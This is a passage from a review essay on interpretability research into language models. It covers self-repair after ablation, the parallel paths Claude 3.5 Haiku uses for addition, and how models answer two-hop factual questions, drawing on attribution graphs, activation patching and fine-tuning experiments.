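Standard ablations are uneven on this scale. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and −2 on its false partner, so that m = 1. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives λ = −1/3, which overshoots the neutral point and produces a weak signal for "false". Setting it to zero on the false statement gives λ = +1/3, which leaves a third of the original signal in place. Zeroing the neuron on both statements therefore amounts to two different experiments, which may explain part of the noise in earlier studies.

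At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later unit r (a neuron, or a direction in the output of a head or MLP layer) contributed to the right verdict. The contributions fell close to a straight line:

contribution of r = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes regardless of the core, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core's signal. For one neuron in Qwen, own is −1.79 and γ is −1.16. The line gives a contribution of −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 when the core is neutral and −0.63 when the core's signal is reversed. The measured values for the intact and reversed cases were about −2.9 and −0.5. The neuron opposes the verdict throughout this range, but it compensates by more than 2 points because it opposes the verdict less when the core's signal is reversed.

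Of the 81 later units that the core could influence, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. γ was negative for 52, the counterweights, and positive for 16, which pass the core's signal on. These proportions don't describe the models in general, because the researchers had picked units whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". They fitted each line to three doses and tested it on two doses in between, where it explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. A unit that switched on only when the signal failed would have produced a bend in the line.

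The coupling is also partly visible in the weights before any dosing or ablation. The more closely a unit's input weights lined up with the core's output, the larger its γ tended to be, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. Versions of the models from before instruction training had the same counterweights, so later training didn't create them.

Still, a straight line alone doesn't rule out a backup. A unit with own = 2 and γ = −2 would contribute 0 in the intact model, 2 with a neutral core and 4 with a reversed one. It would fit the law perfectly and still be a backup that comes in gradually. Whether a unit is an eraser or a backup depends on its contribution in the intact model, which is clearly negative for the strongest counterweights but close to zero for many of the weaker ones in Llama. Some units' contributions even change sign. One neuron in Gemma went from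 −2.1 to +1.1, summed over true and false statements, as the core's signal went from normal to reversed.

Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda, because swapping one signal for another doesn't necessarily shorten the final vector as deletion does. The main experiments cover a single task with a one-word answer. In another test, on the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

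### Repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, offer a way to weigh the mechanisms against each other. They removed heads that retrieve the right name in the name task and split the outcome exactly:

damage left = contribution removed − suppression released − backup response − rescaling

"Suppression released" is the amount by which copy-suppression heads reduce their suppression, and "backup response" is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, removing the ten strongest retrieval heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Backup response made up 0.51 of this and suppression released made up 0.32, which leaves about 0.14 for rescaling.

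They then removed a similar contribution, about 0.8 logits, from Pythia models of six sizes. Four of them are shown here, in logits, with the backup response split into heads and MLP layers:

| Parameters | Removed | Suppression released | Other heads | MLP layers | Rescaling | Damage left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
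| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The two smallest models ended up slightly better at the task than before the damage, while the 12-billion-parameter model recovered only about a third of the loss. The smallest model recovered mostly through released suppression, and the second smallest entirely through other heads. We therefore can't assume that one mechanism does the repair, even in models that share a design and saw the same training data in the same order.

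Copy-suppression heads lowered the correct name's lead by 1.1 logits in the intact 410-million-parameter model but by only 0.2 in the 12-billion-parameter model, so ablation had much less suppression to release in the larger model. This explains the decline in released suppression and fits the counterweight account.

The backup heads fit that account less easily. Gupta and colleagues cut the retrieval heads' output from the input of selected later heads, while the rest of the network still received it. Copy-suppression heads responded to this cut, as expected if they oppose a signal they read directly. The backup heads hardly responded, or did slightly less than before, although they had responded when the retrieval heads were removed entirely. They must be reacting to a change that this removal causes elsewhere in the network. A standing coefficient could still describe such an indirect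 response, but it wouldn't be a simple connection from one component to another.

Backups still matter in larger models. When Gupta and colleagues froze the responding heads of the 12-billion-parameter model at their normal outputs, the damage grew by 0.30 logits, even though the net response of all the other heads had been only 0.07. One possible reason, which they did not test, is that some heads respond helpfully and others harmfully, so their changes mostly cancel.

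They are interested in compression, which makes models cheaper to run by storing weights less precisely or deleting parts. When they stored the retrieval heads' weights in 4 bits, 55% of the loss in the heads' contribution reached the output in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model and 91% in the 12-billion one. OPT, a family of open models from Meta, showed a similar rise. This evidence is too limited to show that self-repair disappears in frontier models. The comparison stops at 12 billion parameters, covers one task, and uses a single trained model of each size, so some of the differences may be due to chance variation in training.

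### Why models compensate at all

McGrath and colleagues found the hydra effect surprising because it protects the model against layer ablation, which never happens in normal use. Parameters that only help after an ablation would seem to be wasted, but researchers have suggested several reasons why training might produce them anyway.

Models can compensate for a removed part without having been trained with dropout. The Chinchilla-type model compensated even though its training used neither dropout nor any similar technique that skips layers. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout led GPT-2 small to develop backups, and it may still strengthen compensation in models trained with it. Testing this would require comparing two models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout.

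**Breakage during training.** McGrath and colleagues suggest that ordinary training could have an effect similar to dropout. Each update changes all the weights at once and may occasionally break a component, so a network that tolerates breakage would learn more steadily. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is conjecture. It would explain why compensation appears in models trained without dropout, and why a model has protection that it never uses after training.

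A network can tolerate some damage without being trained on it. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, using only intact sequences. When they then corrupted 40% of the positions, their main model still gave the right continuation half the time. Further training on sequences with half the numbers corrupted raised that level to 90%. Garg and Beck present recovery from bad input as related to self-repair but distinct from it. This caution is justified because a number sequence repeats its rule many times, so the model can infer the rule from the numbers that survive, whereas the input contains no such copies of an ablated head.

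The pattern of repair is also odd for a safety mechanism, because repair overcorrects on some tokens and does nothing on others. Rushing and Nanda's informal impression is that later layers don't compensate for the loss of induction heads or heads that attend to the previous token, which many tasks rely on. If models had learned backups as a safeguard, those heads would presumably be the first ones protected.

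Under the **iterative inference** hypothesis, each layer refines a provisional answer in the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda's account of the backup heads, in which a later head does a job that has not already been done, would then apply to many other tasks. Later layers would compensate for a removed part through their normal operation, without needing to be trained on damaged models.

Apart from the backup heads in GPT-2 small, the main evidence for the hypothesis that heads write less when their job is already done comes from an experiment in which Rushing and Nanda added a head's own output to its input. Some heads then wrote less of that output, and the reduction grew with the amount added. Other heads wrote more, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. The hypothesis also applies poorly to circuits whose steps must happen in a fixed order, such as the one that determines which name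 the name movers avoid. And if a backup head stayed inactive because it read the earlier head's output directly, hiding that output from it, as Gupta and colleagues did, should have activated it. The hypothesis would need some intermediate component to signal that the job is done.

**Side effects of ablation.** An ablation can put a network into a state that no input would produce, and there is no reason to expect sensible behavior there. Repair by rescaling clearly serves no purpose, since it follows from arithmetic that has nothing to do with damage. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was deliberate, but they suspect that more of it will turn out to be a side effect of this kind.

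Garg and Beck's results show that the size of the disturbance matters. They moved a model's internal state step by step from its value on intact input toward its value on corrupted input. A quarter of the way along, the output had changed about as a linear approximation predicted. At the full distance, the approximation's error was about eight times as large for inputs where the model went wrong as for those where it recovered. The effects of a large intervention can therefore be poor evidence of how the network ordinarily operates.

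But side effects can't explain everything. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues studied responded even to doses between 1 and −1, which keep the core neurons between their natural values for a statement and its partner. This still isn't fully normal operation, because it's unusual for a "false" signal in the core to occur with a true statement elsewhere. The stronger evidence is that the counterweights and copy-suppression heads already oppose the answer before any intervention.

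That part of the compensation depends on the model suppressing its own answer, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that this suppression corrects an overshoot. In the four smaller Pythia models, the right name's lead over the wrong one rises above its final value in the middle layers and then falls back. In the two largest, the lead climbs to its final value without overshooting, and these models also have little suppression. Across training checkpoints of four models, suppression broadly followed the size of the overshoot, though this is only a correlation. The overshoot also depends on what the right name is compared with. When the researchers compared it with the average of all other tokens instead of the one competing name, its lead was highest at the final layer in all six models.

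## Approximate and exact paths in addition

A name mover and its backup can each supply the same name, so one can replace the other. A model can also use two paths that supply different parts of the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, answers 36 + 59 without writing any steps. One path estimates the size of the sum, another finds its last digit, and the model needs both to get 95.

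### Building an attribution graph

The evidence is an attribution graph, a diagram of what influenced what inside the model on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one. Single neurons often respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers using more interpretable units called features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Training rewards accurate imitation and penalizes activating many features at once. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

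For each prompt, the researchers put these features in place of the MLP layers. They hold the attention patterns (which positions each head reads from) and the rescaling factors at their values from the real run. They also add back whatever the features failed to reproduce, as "error nodes". On that prompt, the result matches the original model's output exactly. With so much held fixed, the input to any feature t is a plain sum over the earlier nodes s:

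input to t = Σ (activation of s × weight from s to t)

Each term is one arrow in the graph. The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers delete about nine-tenths of the nodes and group similar features by hand. The deletion reduces the behavior explained by about 20%. To find out what the addition features do, they recorded each one's activity at the equals sign on all 10,000 problems from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99.

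### Two paths to 95

On the size path, features for "roughly 36" and "roughly 60" activate a feature for adding numbers of about those sizes. That feature activates another for "the sum is near 92". On the last-digit path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates one for "the sum ends in 5". Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of intermediate precision. The paths together activate features for sums ending in 95, and the model answers 95.

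The middle step on each path works like an entry in an addition table, and the model can't skip it. A feature's input is a part from the first number plus a part from the second. Suppose a single feature detected "the sum is 5" directly, so it was active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The four parts that make up those inputs also make up the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the two pairs have the same total input. The feature would therefore also be active on at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, even though their sums are 4 and 6.

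A simplified example shows how the paths combine. Suppose that the size path adds 2 to the logit of every number from 88 to 97, and the last-digit path adds 2 to the logit of every number ending in 5:

| Candidate | Size path | Last-digit path | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 92 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 95 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If either path is missing, 95 ties with at least nine other numbers. When both are present, 95 scores highest because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. The paths are additive if we measure logits and complementary if we measure the answer, and by neither measure is one a backup for the other.

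Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting groups of features in Haiku itself to the negative of their normal values. Suppressing "ends in 6" shut down the rest of the last-digit path but left "the sum is near 92" mostly intact, and the model answered 98 with high confidence. Suppressing the rough-size features shut down the size path but did not affect the last-digit path. When they suppressed the feature for the 6-and-9 pair, the model's answers spread over a range of about 5, as one would expect if it still represented the approximate size.

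The new last digits are harder to explain. The 8 in 98 is what 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, from 6 + 6, but it produced 91. Setting features to negative values is also a stronger intervention than removing them, so part of the effect may be spoofing.

In a cleaner test, Haiku had to predict the publication year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The same feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active on this prompt. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which has the correct last digit for 9 + 9. The last-digit path therefore also operates on prompts that don't look like sums.

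### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs gave partial explanations. Haiku's features had a reconstruction error of about 22%, and the error nodes stand in for what the features miss without explaining it. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it shows that information moved from "36" to the equals sign but not why the heads moved it. The imitation may also reach the right output by a different mechanism from the original model's. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both in the same way, the two changed similarly one layer later, but the differences grew in later layers.

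The graph also normally shows only active features, so a fully dormant backup would not appear in it. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for features that are "one ablation away" from being active, which is close to what conditional co-ablation does for heads.

The interventions also kept the attention patterns fixed, so Haiku could not compensate by shifting attention, as GPT-2 small does. The experiments are good evidence that Haiku uses the last-digit path, but weaker evidence that nothing could replace it.

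### The model's explanation

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the sum in one word. It answered 95 and, when asked how it got that, said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). The graph for the one-word answer contained the same features as before and nothing resembling this procedure. They attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text but learned to add through weight changes that no text describes.

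Barez and colleagues list this case among unfaithful chains of thought, but the explanation isn't a chain of thought in the sense used here, because it came after the 95 and can't have helped to produce it. Had the model written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" first, those words might have been part of the pathway to the answer. The exchange therefore tests whether Haiku can describe a finished computation, not whether reasoning written before an answer is faithful. A model could describe its computation wrongly and still use every line of its written work.

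Barez and colleagues classify the case as a "latent shortcut", where the written account is "lossy, not false". They say Haiku uses table lookups as well as ordinary addition and leaves the lookups out of its account. In the graph, though, the lookups are steps in the addition itself, so the account would be lossy only if Haiku also carried a one somewhere.

### Many heuristics

Other studies of arithmetic describe the mechanism differently. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts these studies into algorithmic and heuristic camps, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still treats a unified account as an open problem.

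*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) makes the main case for heuristics. They studied Llama3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on problems with two numbers and one of the four basic operations. Activation patching showed that in Llama3-8B a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers from about layer 16 onward produce the answer. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) found a similar boundary for three-digit addition, after which the model could largely do without attention.

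About 1.5% of the neurons in those later MLP layers, 200 per layer, were enough to produce most of the correct answers. Each of these neurons tends to respond to a simple pattern and raise the logits of answers that fit it. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, so it helps with 226 − 68 = 158 without singling out 158. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to such patterns, though the researchers had chosen the list of patterns.

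They then removed all the neurons of one type and tested problems that fit its pattern. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, so most answers were still correct, partly because other types of neuron supported them. Removing neurons of all the types relevant to a given problem lowered accuracy far more. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

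A single heuristic can therefore look nearly redundant even when the model needs the group it belongs to. The same may be true of the features in Haiku's last-digit path. Parts can look redundant or complementary depending on how many the experimenter removes at once.

### Numbers as helices

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, make the case for an algorithm. They found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent a number a partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles, like hands on dials of different sizes. Their formula uses nine quantities: a itself, plus cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The combined shape is a generalized helix. To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on each dial. For 36 and 59 this gives:

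| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Combined angle | What it says about the sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The dial with period 10 plays the same role as Haiku's last-digit path, and the size term and the dial with period 100 together play roughly the same role as its size path. In principle, the dial with period 100 and a rough idea of size would be enough to find the answer. But neighboring numbers are only 3.6° apart on that dial, compared with 36° on the dial with period 10, so a small error in the angle gives the wrong number. The last-digit path complements the size path because the size estimate is imprecise, and a model with a precise enough estimate wouldn't need it.

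Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching. They ran GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first number and replaced the activation at that number with one rebuilt from the helix for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for one rebuilt from powers of the right number. Removing the helix directions did about as much damage as removing the whole activation. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses the helix to represent the numbers.

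The evidence for the algorithm is weaker. The MLP layers would have to combine the angles using identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

and Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate this step. They saw MLP layers 14 to 18 in GPT-J read the two numbers' helices and build one for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer, but not how the building works. They also found the sum's helix less influential in Llama3.1-8B, and they allow that their algorithm may be one of several working together.

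The helix and heuristics accounts can both be correct, since a neuron that responds to even sums or to sums near 92 could be reading from the helix. Ameisen and colleagues see their features as high- and low-precision versions of the dials, but say that some important features, such as those for sums starting with a particular digit, don't fit the periodic description.

### Clocks and pizzas

Kantamneni and Tegmark took their algorithm from small networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that such networks can solve this task in two ways. Both represent the numbers a and b as points on several circles. The "clock" algorithm multiplies the points' coordinates to add their angles, as in the identity above. The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points and works with the result, which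 lies inside the circle.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, give the formulas. On a circle with frequency k, the average of the two points is

cos(k(a − b)/2) × (cos(k(a + b)/2), sin(k(a + b)/2))

The MLP layer then doubles the angle, and the circle adds this to the logit of a candidate answer c:

|cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c))

The clock's version has only the second factor, which is highest when c is the right answer. The first factor identifies the pizza algorithm because it depends on how far apart a and b are. On a 12-hour dial, 9 and 3 are opposite each other, so their average is the center of the circle, the factor is 0, and that circle gives no information about the sum. On a circle that turns twice as fast, 9 and 3 fall on the same point and the factor is 1. The pizza algorithm therefore needs several circles, so that some give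 information about the sum when others don't.

Two networks that combine angles differently can still share an algorithm at a coarser level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that in both kinds of network, each group of neurons with the same frequency picks out a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the right answer is the one the groups agree on. Haiku's "carry the one" might also be correct at a coarser level, even though no single feature in the graph matches it.

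### Looking for the carry

The first part of Haiku's explanation matches the graph best. The model does combine the 6 and the 9, though the graph shows only that the sum ends in 5, not that it is 15. The part about the tens matches less well, because the size path uses the approximate sizes of the whole numbers, not the digits 3 and 5.

The carry is harder to judge. If the answer is the number ending in 5 that is closest to the size estimate, then anyone can calculate a carry from it:

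carry = (answer − last digit)/10 − sum of the tens digits = (95 − 5)/10 − 8 = 1

This works for any correct method of addition, so it isn't evidence that the model carried anything. "Carried the 1" is a correct coarse description only if some internal state plays the role of the carry. That state should depend only on whether the ones digits add up to 10 or more, and changing it should change the answer by 10.

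Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, looked for such a state in Llama3.1-8B by searching for a direction in the model's activations that they could swap between problems to transfer the carry. For example, if the carry of 0 from 18 + 11 replaces the carry of 1 in 27 + 64, the answer should change from 91 to 81. The standard search failed, but a slightly more flexible one succeeded. The second result would usually count as good evidence that the model uses a carry.

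But the search had joined two directions that appear to be unrelated in the model's normal operation. Activity along one differs between problems with and without a carry, and experimenters can shift the answer by ten by pushing along the other. Sutter and colleagues could also use the first direction to shift answers by amounts other than ten. When they removed both directions, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. They acknowledge that later components might have compensated for the loss, so the small drop is strong evidence but not proof that the model doesn't use the two directions.

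*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) reports a similar result in Olmo-3-7B. Simple classifiers could read the carries from the model's activations, but swapping the carries between problems rarely had the right effect. A learned swap produced the predicted answer in 1 of 64 test pairs early in post-training and 8 of 64 at the end. Directly patching the activations before the relevant column never produced it. Dalton notes that the interventions may have missed a carry spread over many places in the model.

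A third possibility lies between a size estimate and a textbook carry. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers, writing the answer from the left. The model has to write each digit before the digits to its right, so it needs some idea of what they will carry over. Wen and colleagues propose that it estimates a continuous quantity and rounds it down:

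carry = ⌊ r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + … ⌋

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. For the tens digit of 36 + 59, the quantity is 15/10 = 1.5, which rounds down to 1. In the model's final layer, activations varied smoothly with this quantity, and errors clustered between the regions for neighboring digits. This is evidence about what the activations contain, but it doesn't establish that the model computes its carry this way.

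The three accounts predict different mistakes. A rounded carry should fail most often near a whole number, such as when the next column adds up to 9 or 10. If a model combined an estimate of the whole sum with an exact last digit, its answer would be wrong by ten whenever the estimate was off by more than 5, whatever the ones digits were. A textbook carry would not make errors cluster at 9 and 10 either. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found many such borderline errors when leading models of 2025 added long numbers. Together with misaligned digits, they made up 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1 and 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. This favors the rounded carry for long sums, where a model writes the answer piece by piece, but Haiku may well handle a two-digit sum differently.

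Researchers could test whether Haiku carried the 1 by looking for a state that is the same for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and 5 + 5, whatever the tens digits are, and checking whether switching it off turns 95 into 85. Removing that state should also disrupt sums with a carry more than sums without one. If the only way to get 85 is to lower an estimate of the whole sum, then "carried the 1" describes how people are taught to add but not how Haiku did it. The graph suggests that Haiku did not carry the 1, because its size path takes both full numbers as input.

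## Direct and step-by-step routes in two-hop questions

Claude 3.5 Haiku needs both of its addition paths to calculate that 36 + 59 = 95, but when it recalls facts, it can have two paths to the same word, and one of them may be enough. Lindsey and colleagues found such a pair with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin".

This is a two-hop question, meaning that it asks for a fact about something it describes but doesn't name. Answering it step by step takes two facts:

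Dallas → (is in the state of) → Texas → (has the capital) → Austin

Texas is the bridge entity, which is the answer to the first hop and the subject of the second. On the compositional route, the model derives "Texas" in its activations and uses it to retrieve "Austin". On a shortcut route, it reaches "Austin" without "Texas". It might associate Dallas with Austin because the names often appear together, use a similar sentence memorized in training, or default to a city that is often the right answer to such questions.

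### Dallas, Texas and Austin

The attribution graph for this prompt contains both routes. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", while features for "capital" activate others that lead the model to name a capital. Together, the "Texas" and capital-naming features activate features for the output "Austin". The "Dallas" features also connect directly to the "Austin" features.

Lindsey and colleagues then intervened in Haiku itself. When they set the "Dallas" features to a negative multiple of their normal values, the "Texas" and "Austin" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. For their main test, they ran the prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" to find the features for California. They then suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" on the original Dallas prompt, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

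The swap is strong evidence that the bridge influences the answer. It doesn't tell us whether the model needed the bridge, because the swap removes support for "Austin" and adds support for a competitor at the same time. Suppose that the compositional route adds 4 to the logit of the capital of whichever state is active, the direct association adds 2 to "Austin", and the best other answer has a logit of 1:

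| Texas features | Logit of "Austin" | Logit of "Sacramento" | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 4 + 2 = 6 | 0 | Austin |
| Removed | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 | Austin |
| Replaced by California | 0 + 2 = 2 | 4 | Sacramento |

In this example the direct association is enough to produce "Austin" by itself, yet the swap still changes the answer, so a successful swap doesn't rule out a sufficient direct route. A failed swap doesn't rule out a working step-by-step route either. If the association added 5 points instead of 2, "Austin" would still win after the swap, 5 to 4, even though the Texas features had contributed 4 points in the normal run.

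Removing "Texas" without replacing it would test the shortcut better. Setting the "Texas" features to negative values would be a stronger intervention than removing them. Suppressing "Dallas" doesn't help distinguish the two routes, because both start there.

### Recalling the bridge and using it

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) was an early large study of hidden two-hop recall. It tested Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder.

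The researchers tested each hop separately. For the first, they took the model's activation at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it into a prediction, as if it were the final vector. They measured recall as the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder" in that prediction. They then checked whether recall was higher with "Superstition" in the prompt than with another song, such as "Thriller". At the best layer, recall was higher for 71% of prompts in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, compared with 50% by chance.

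A song title might make a model recall the singer whatever the prompt asks, so the researchers also kept the song and changed the relation, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". Recall was higher with the original relation for 63% of prompts in the smallest model and 76% in the largest.

For the second hop, they nudged the activation x in the direction that raises recall fastest:

nudged activation = x + α × ∇recall(x)

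If the model uses the bridge, a small increase in α should make its predictions more like those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened for 64% of prompts in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, again with chance at 50%, so larger models were no better at using the bridge even though they were better at recalling it.

In the smallest model, both tests succeeded on up to 46% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. Two unrelated tests with separate success rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed about 45% of the time, so this result isn't evidence of a special link between the two hops. Results also varied widely between prompt types. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 types passed both tests on more than 64% of their prompts, the paper's threshold for strong evidence.

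These percentages measure how often the bridge moves the predictions in the right direction, but not how far. A prompt can pass both tests even when the answer comes almost entirely from a direct association. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the pathway they looked for may not be the one that largely determines the answer, and that the model may retrieve the same information in other ways.

They also point out that this matters for editing the facts stored in a model. If the model works out the answer from the bridge, Stevie Wonder, then changing the stored fact about his mother should also change the model's answer about the mother of the singer of "Superstition". If the model has stored the longer fact separately, the edit won't carry over.

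### The order of the two hops

The compositional route must run in order, since a model can't look up the capital of Texas before working out "Texas". Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this order in six LLaMA and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. One of their questions was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono.

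They first tried to exclude shortcuts by shortening each question in two ways. If a model still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is", it was probably guessing a popular name. If it gave the same answer to "The spouse of Imagine is", it was probably relying on an association between the song and Ono. In either case, they discarded the question for that model. This removed 10% to 14% of their 82,020 questions, depending on the model.

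To see what an activation contained, they copied it into a different prompt that leads the model to name and describe an entity. If the model then described John Lennon, they counted the bridge as resolved. In the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B, the bridge first became readable at the end of "Imagine" around layer 8 on average, and the answer at the last word around layer 17. The order was the same in the other models, though in LLaMA 3 70B the gap was only about 4 of 80 layers.

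The order fits the compositional route, but the bridge wasn't always visible. In LLaMA 2 13B, it was readable at the end of "Imagine" in 49% of the questions the model answered correctly and 48% of those it got wrong. For the remaining correct answers, either the method missed the bridge or the model didn't use it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), which reviews this and later work, describes a disconnect between forming a representation of the bridge and reasoning with it.

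Biran and colleagues also blocked the last word from attending to "Imagine", seven layers at a time. If the answer changed, they concluded that important information had been moving between those positions. But any direct association between "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" would have to travel between the same two positions, so blocking the attention cuts both the direct and the step-by-step route.

They attribute failures to the first hop sometimes finishing too late, which leaves the second hop only the remaining layers, and these may not contain the fact it needs. They tested this by back-patching, which means copying an activation from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and running the model onward from there. This in effect gives the model some of its layers twice. On questions that a model got wrong even though it had learned both facts, back-patching produced the right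 answer for 32% to 66% of them, depending on the model and the position.

Those figures don't measure how many failures a user could fix in practice, because a question counted as fixed if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs. The fixes also don't prove that the model had used the bridge, since a second pass could strengthen a weak direct association. The filter makes this less likely but can't exclude it, because an association may be too weak to produce the answer to a shortened question and still contribute to the full one.

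### Questions without shortcuts

A stricter approach is to keep only questions whose first and last entities are unlikely to have appeared together in training. For example, "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" needs this check because a model could easily guess the answer, the United States, from her name alone.

On a test set that excluded such cases, the best models of 2024 answered about 80% of the questions with a country as the bridge but only about 5% of those with a year as the bridge, counting only questions for which the model knew both separate facts. A single score for two-hop reasoning would hide this difference. The success with countries makes it plausible that a model could also use a US state as a bridge.

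Removing the shortcuts from a test set is still difficult. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to estimate which names appeared together by searching other collections of text. The search may miss a document, or a model may have learned the association from documents that used other names for the same things.

Even a perfect filter wouldn't settle how a model answers the Dallas question, because Dallas and Austin appear together in many documents and the filter would therefore remove the question. Biran and colleagues' filter would also remove it for any model that completes "The capital of Dallas is" with "Austin". Filters keep questions on which only the compositional route is likely to work. Results on those questions can show that a model is able to take that route, but the filters leave out the questions on which both routes might be active.

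### Facts that a model learned separately

Using invented facts avoids the problem of not knowing what a model saw in training. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, made up 693 sets of facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on them. For 450 of the sets, training also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), with and without written steps, to teach the models how to combine facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts.

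The models learned these separate facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Llama and Qwen assigned the correct city no higher probability than a city chosen at random from the other answers.

Balesni and colleagues then tested whether the facts were stored in the wrong order, as Biran and colleagues' explanation would suggest. They pointed out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by luck, so bad ordering alone can't explain a score at chance. They also trained the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, but the model still failed. Extra training that rewarded it for representing the bridge in a middle layer didn't help either, because what it learned didn't carry over to new bridges.

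Two changes did help. The first was to put both facts in the same training document or in the prompt. The same-document result is ambiguous because the model may have learned a new shortcut, predicting "Showing" directly from "Russ". The researchers suggest this as a possible explanation.

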